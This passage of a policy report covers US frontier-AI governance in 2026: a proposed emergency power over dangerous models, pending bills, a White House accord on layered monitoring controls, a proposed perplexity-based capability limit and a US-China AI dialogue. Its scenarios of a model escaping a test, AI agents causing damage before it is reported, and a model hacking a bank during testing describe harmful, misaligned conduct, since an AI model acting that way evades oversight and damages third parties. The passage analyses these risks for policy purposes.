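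Officials could use that emergency power to stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own research, which would address the harm that withholding can't prevent. It would also give the Commerce Department a stated standard, which it didn't have in June. But officials would have difficulty knowing when to use the power, because they would depend on audits and developers' reports, and a group of AI agents could do its damage before anyone reported it. The computing threshold could also miss some dangerous models, such as smaller ones made by distillation.

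American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model like Mythos, and opponents treat this as a reason not to have the rules. It would be a good reason if the rules were meant to control Chinese models, but an American model that escapes from a test can do the same damage whether or not China has any rules. Since the rules can't stop Chinese releases, though, they can't replace patching software.

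In early December the bill was far from becoming law. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, had published an outline of a stricter version on 19 November that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but to pass a law they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

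Of the three policies, only the argument for fewer rules had led to a new statute. Chip controls had a Commerce Department rule and were close to a second success in Congress. Binding safety rules for frontier models existed in Congress only as bills and outlines.

### The White House accord

Trump prefers companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models agreed to set up:

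1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The controls start during training, so they should cover models that a company never releases. That is an improvement on a review that begins 30 days before a launch. But a company can follow all four steps and still release any model it wants. The signatories didn't agree on any level of danger at which they would withhold a model or stop training it, and each company can choose its own auditor.

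OpenAI had announced the day before that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The accord would have helped OpenAI find the fault in that model, but shelving it would still have been voluntary. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

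### A common limit on capability

Jakub Pachocki proposed on 22 November that AI developers commit to common limits on how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety research may not keep up.

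He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of 1/4, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

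A perplexity limit has a practical advantage over testing a finished model for dangerous skills. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop at the limit before they had a dangerous model to withhold. The limit would apply equally to models for sale and for internal use.

Perplexity is a poor measure of some dangers, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Better tools also help, as Mozilla found. Pachocki allows for "other measurements", which would have to cover these cases. Companies would also have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Otherwise two equally capable models could get different scores.

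Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, so his proposal doesn't yet require developers to do anything. Altman endorsed it and connected it to the White House accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop safety standards together. Altman also wants shared norms for challenging a company's evidence that a new model is safe by the time anyone first uses it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. That could let outsiders scrutinize a model when the company first uses it internally, instead of when it is released.

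A shared limit would address Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its promise to pause, because no signatory would have to stop while the others continued. If Chinese developers didn't sign, American companies could pause at the limit only as long as their lead lasted.

### The dialogue with China

In February 2026 the American delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Seven months later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from each side, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Kelly,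 Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause. In November, he announced that the AI dialogue with China had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them.

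The dialogue doesn't oblige any developer in either country to test, withhold or stop training a model. But if an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning from Washington through the incident channel could prevent them from retaliating. Washington could send that warning only if the developer noticed the break-in and reported it promptly.

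Talks about testing could also be useful. If American officials showed their Chinese counterparts how to add tests for hacking ability to China's existing checks, a Chinese company might discover what its model could do before publishing the weights. The two governments wouldn't need to trust each other much for this, since neither wants criminals to have a model that can hack. They would have to be careful about what they shared, because a detailed test of hacking ability can also help a developer train a model to hack.
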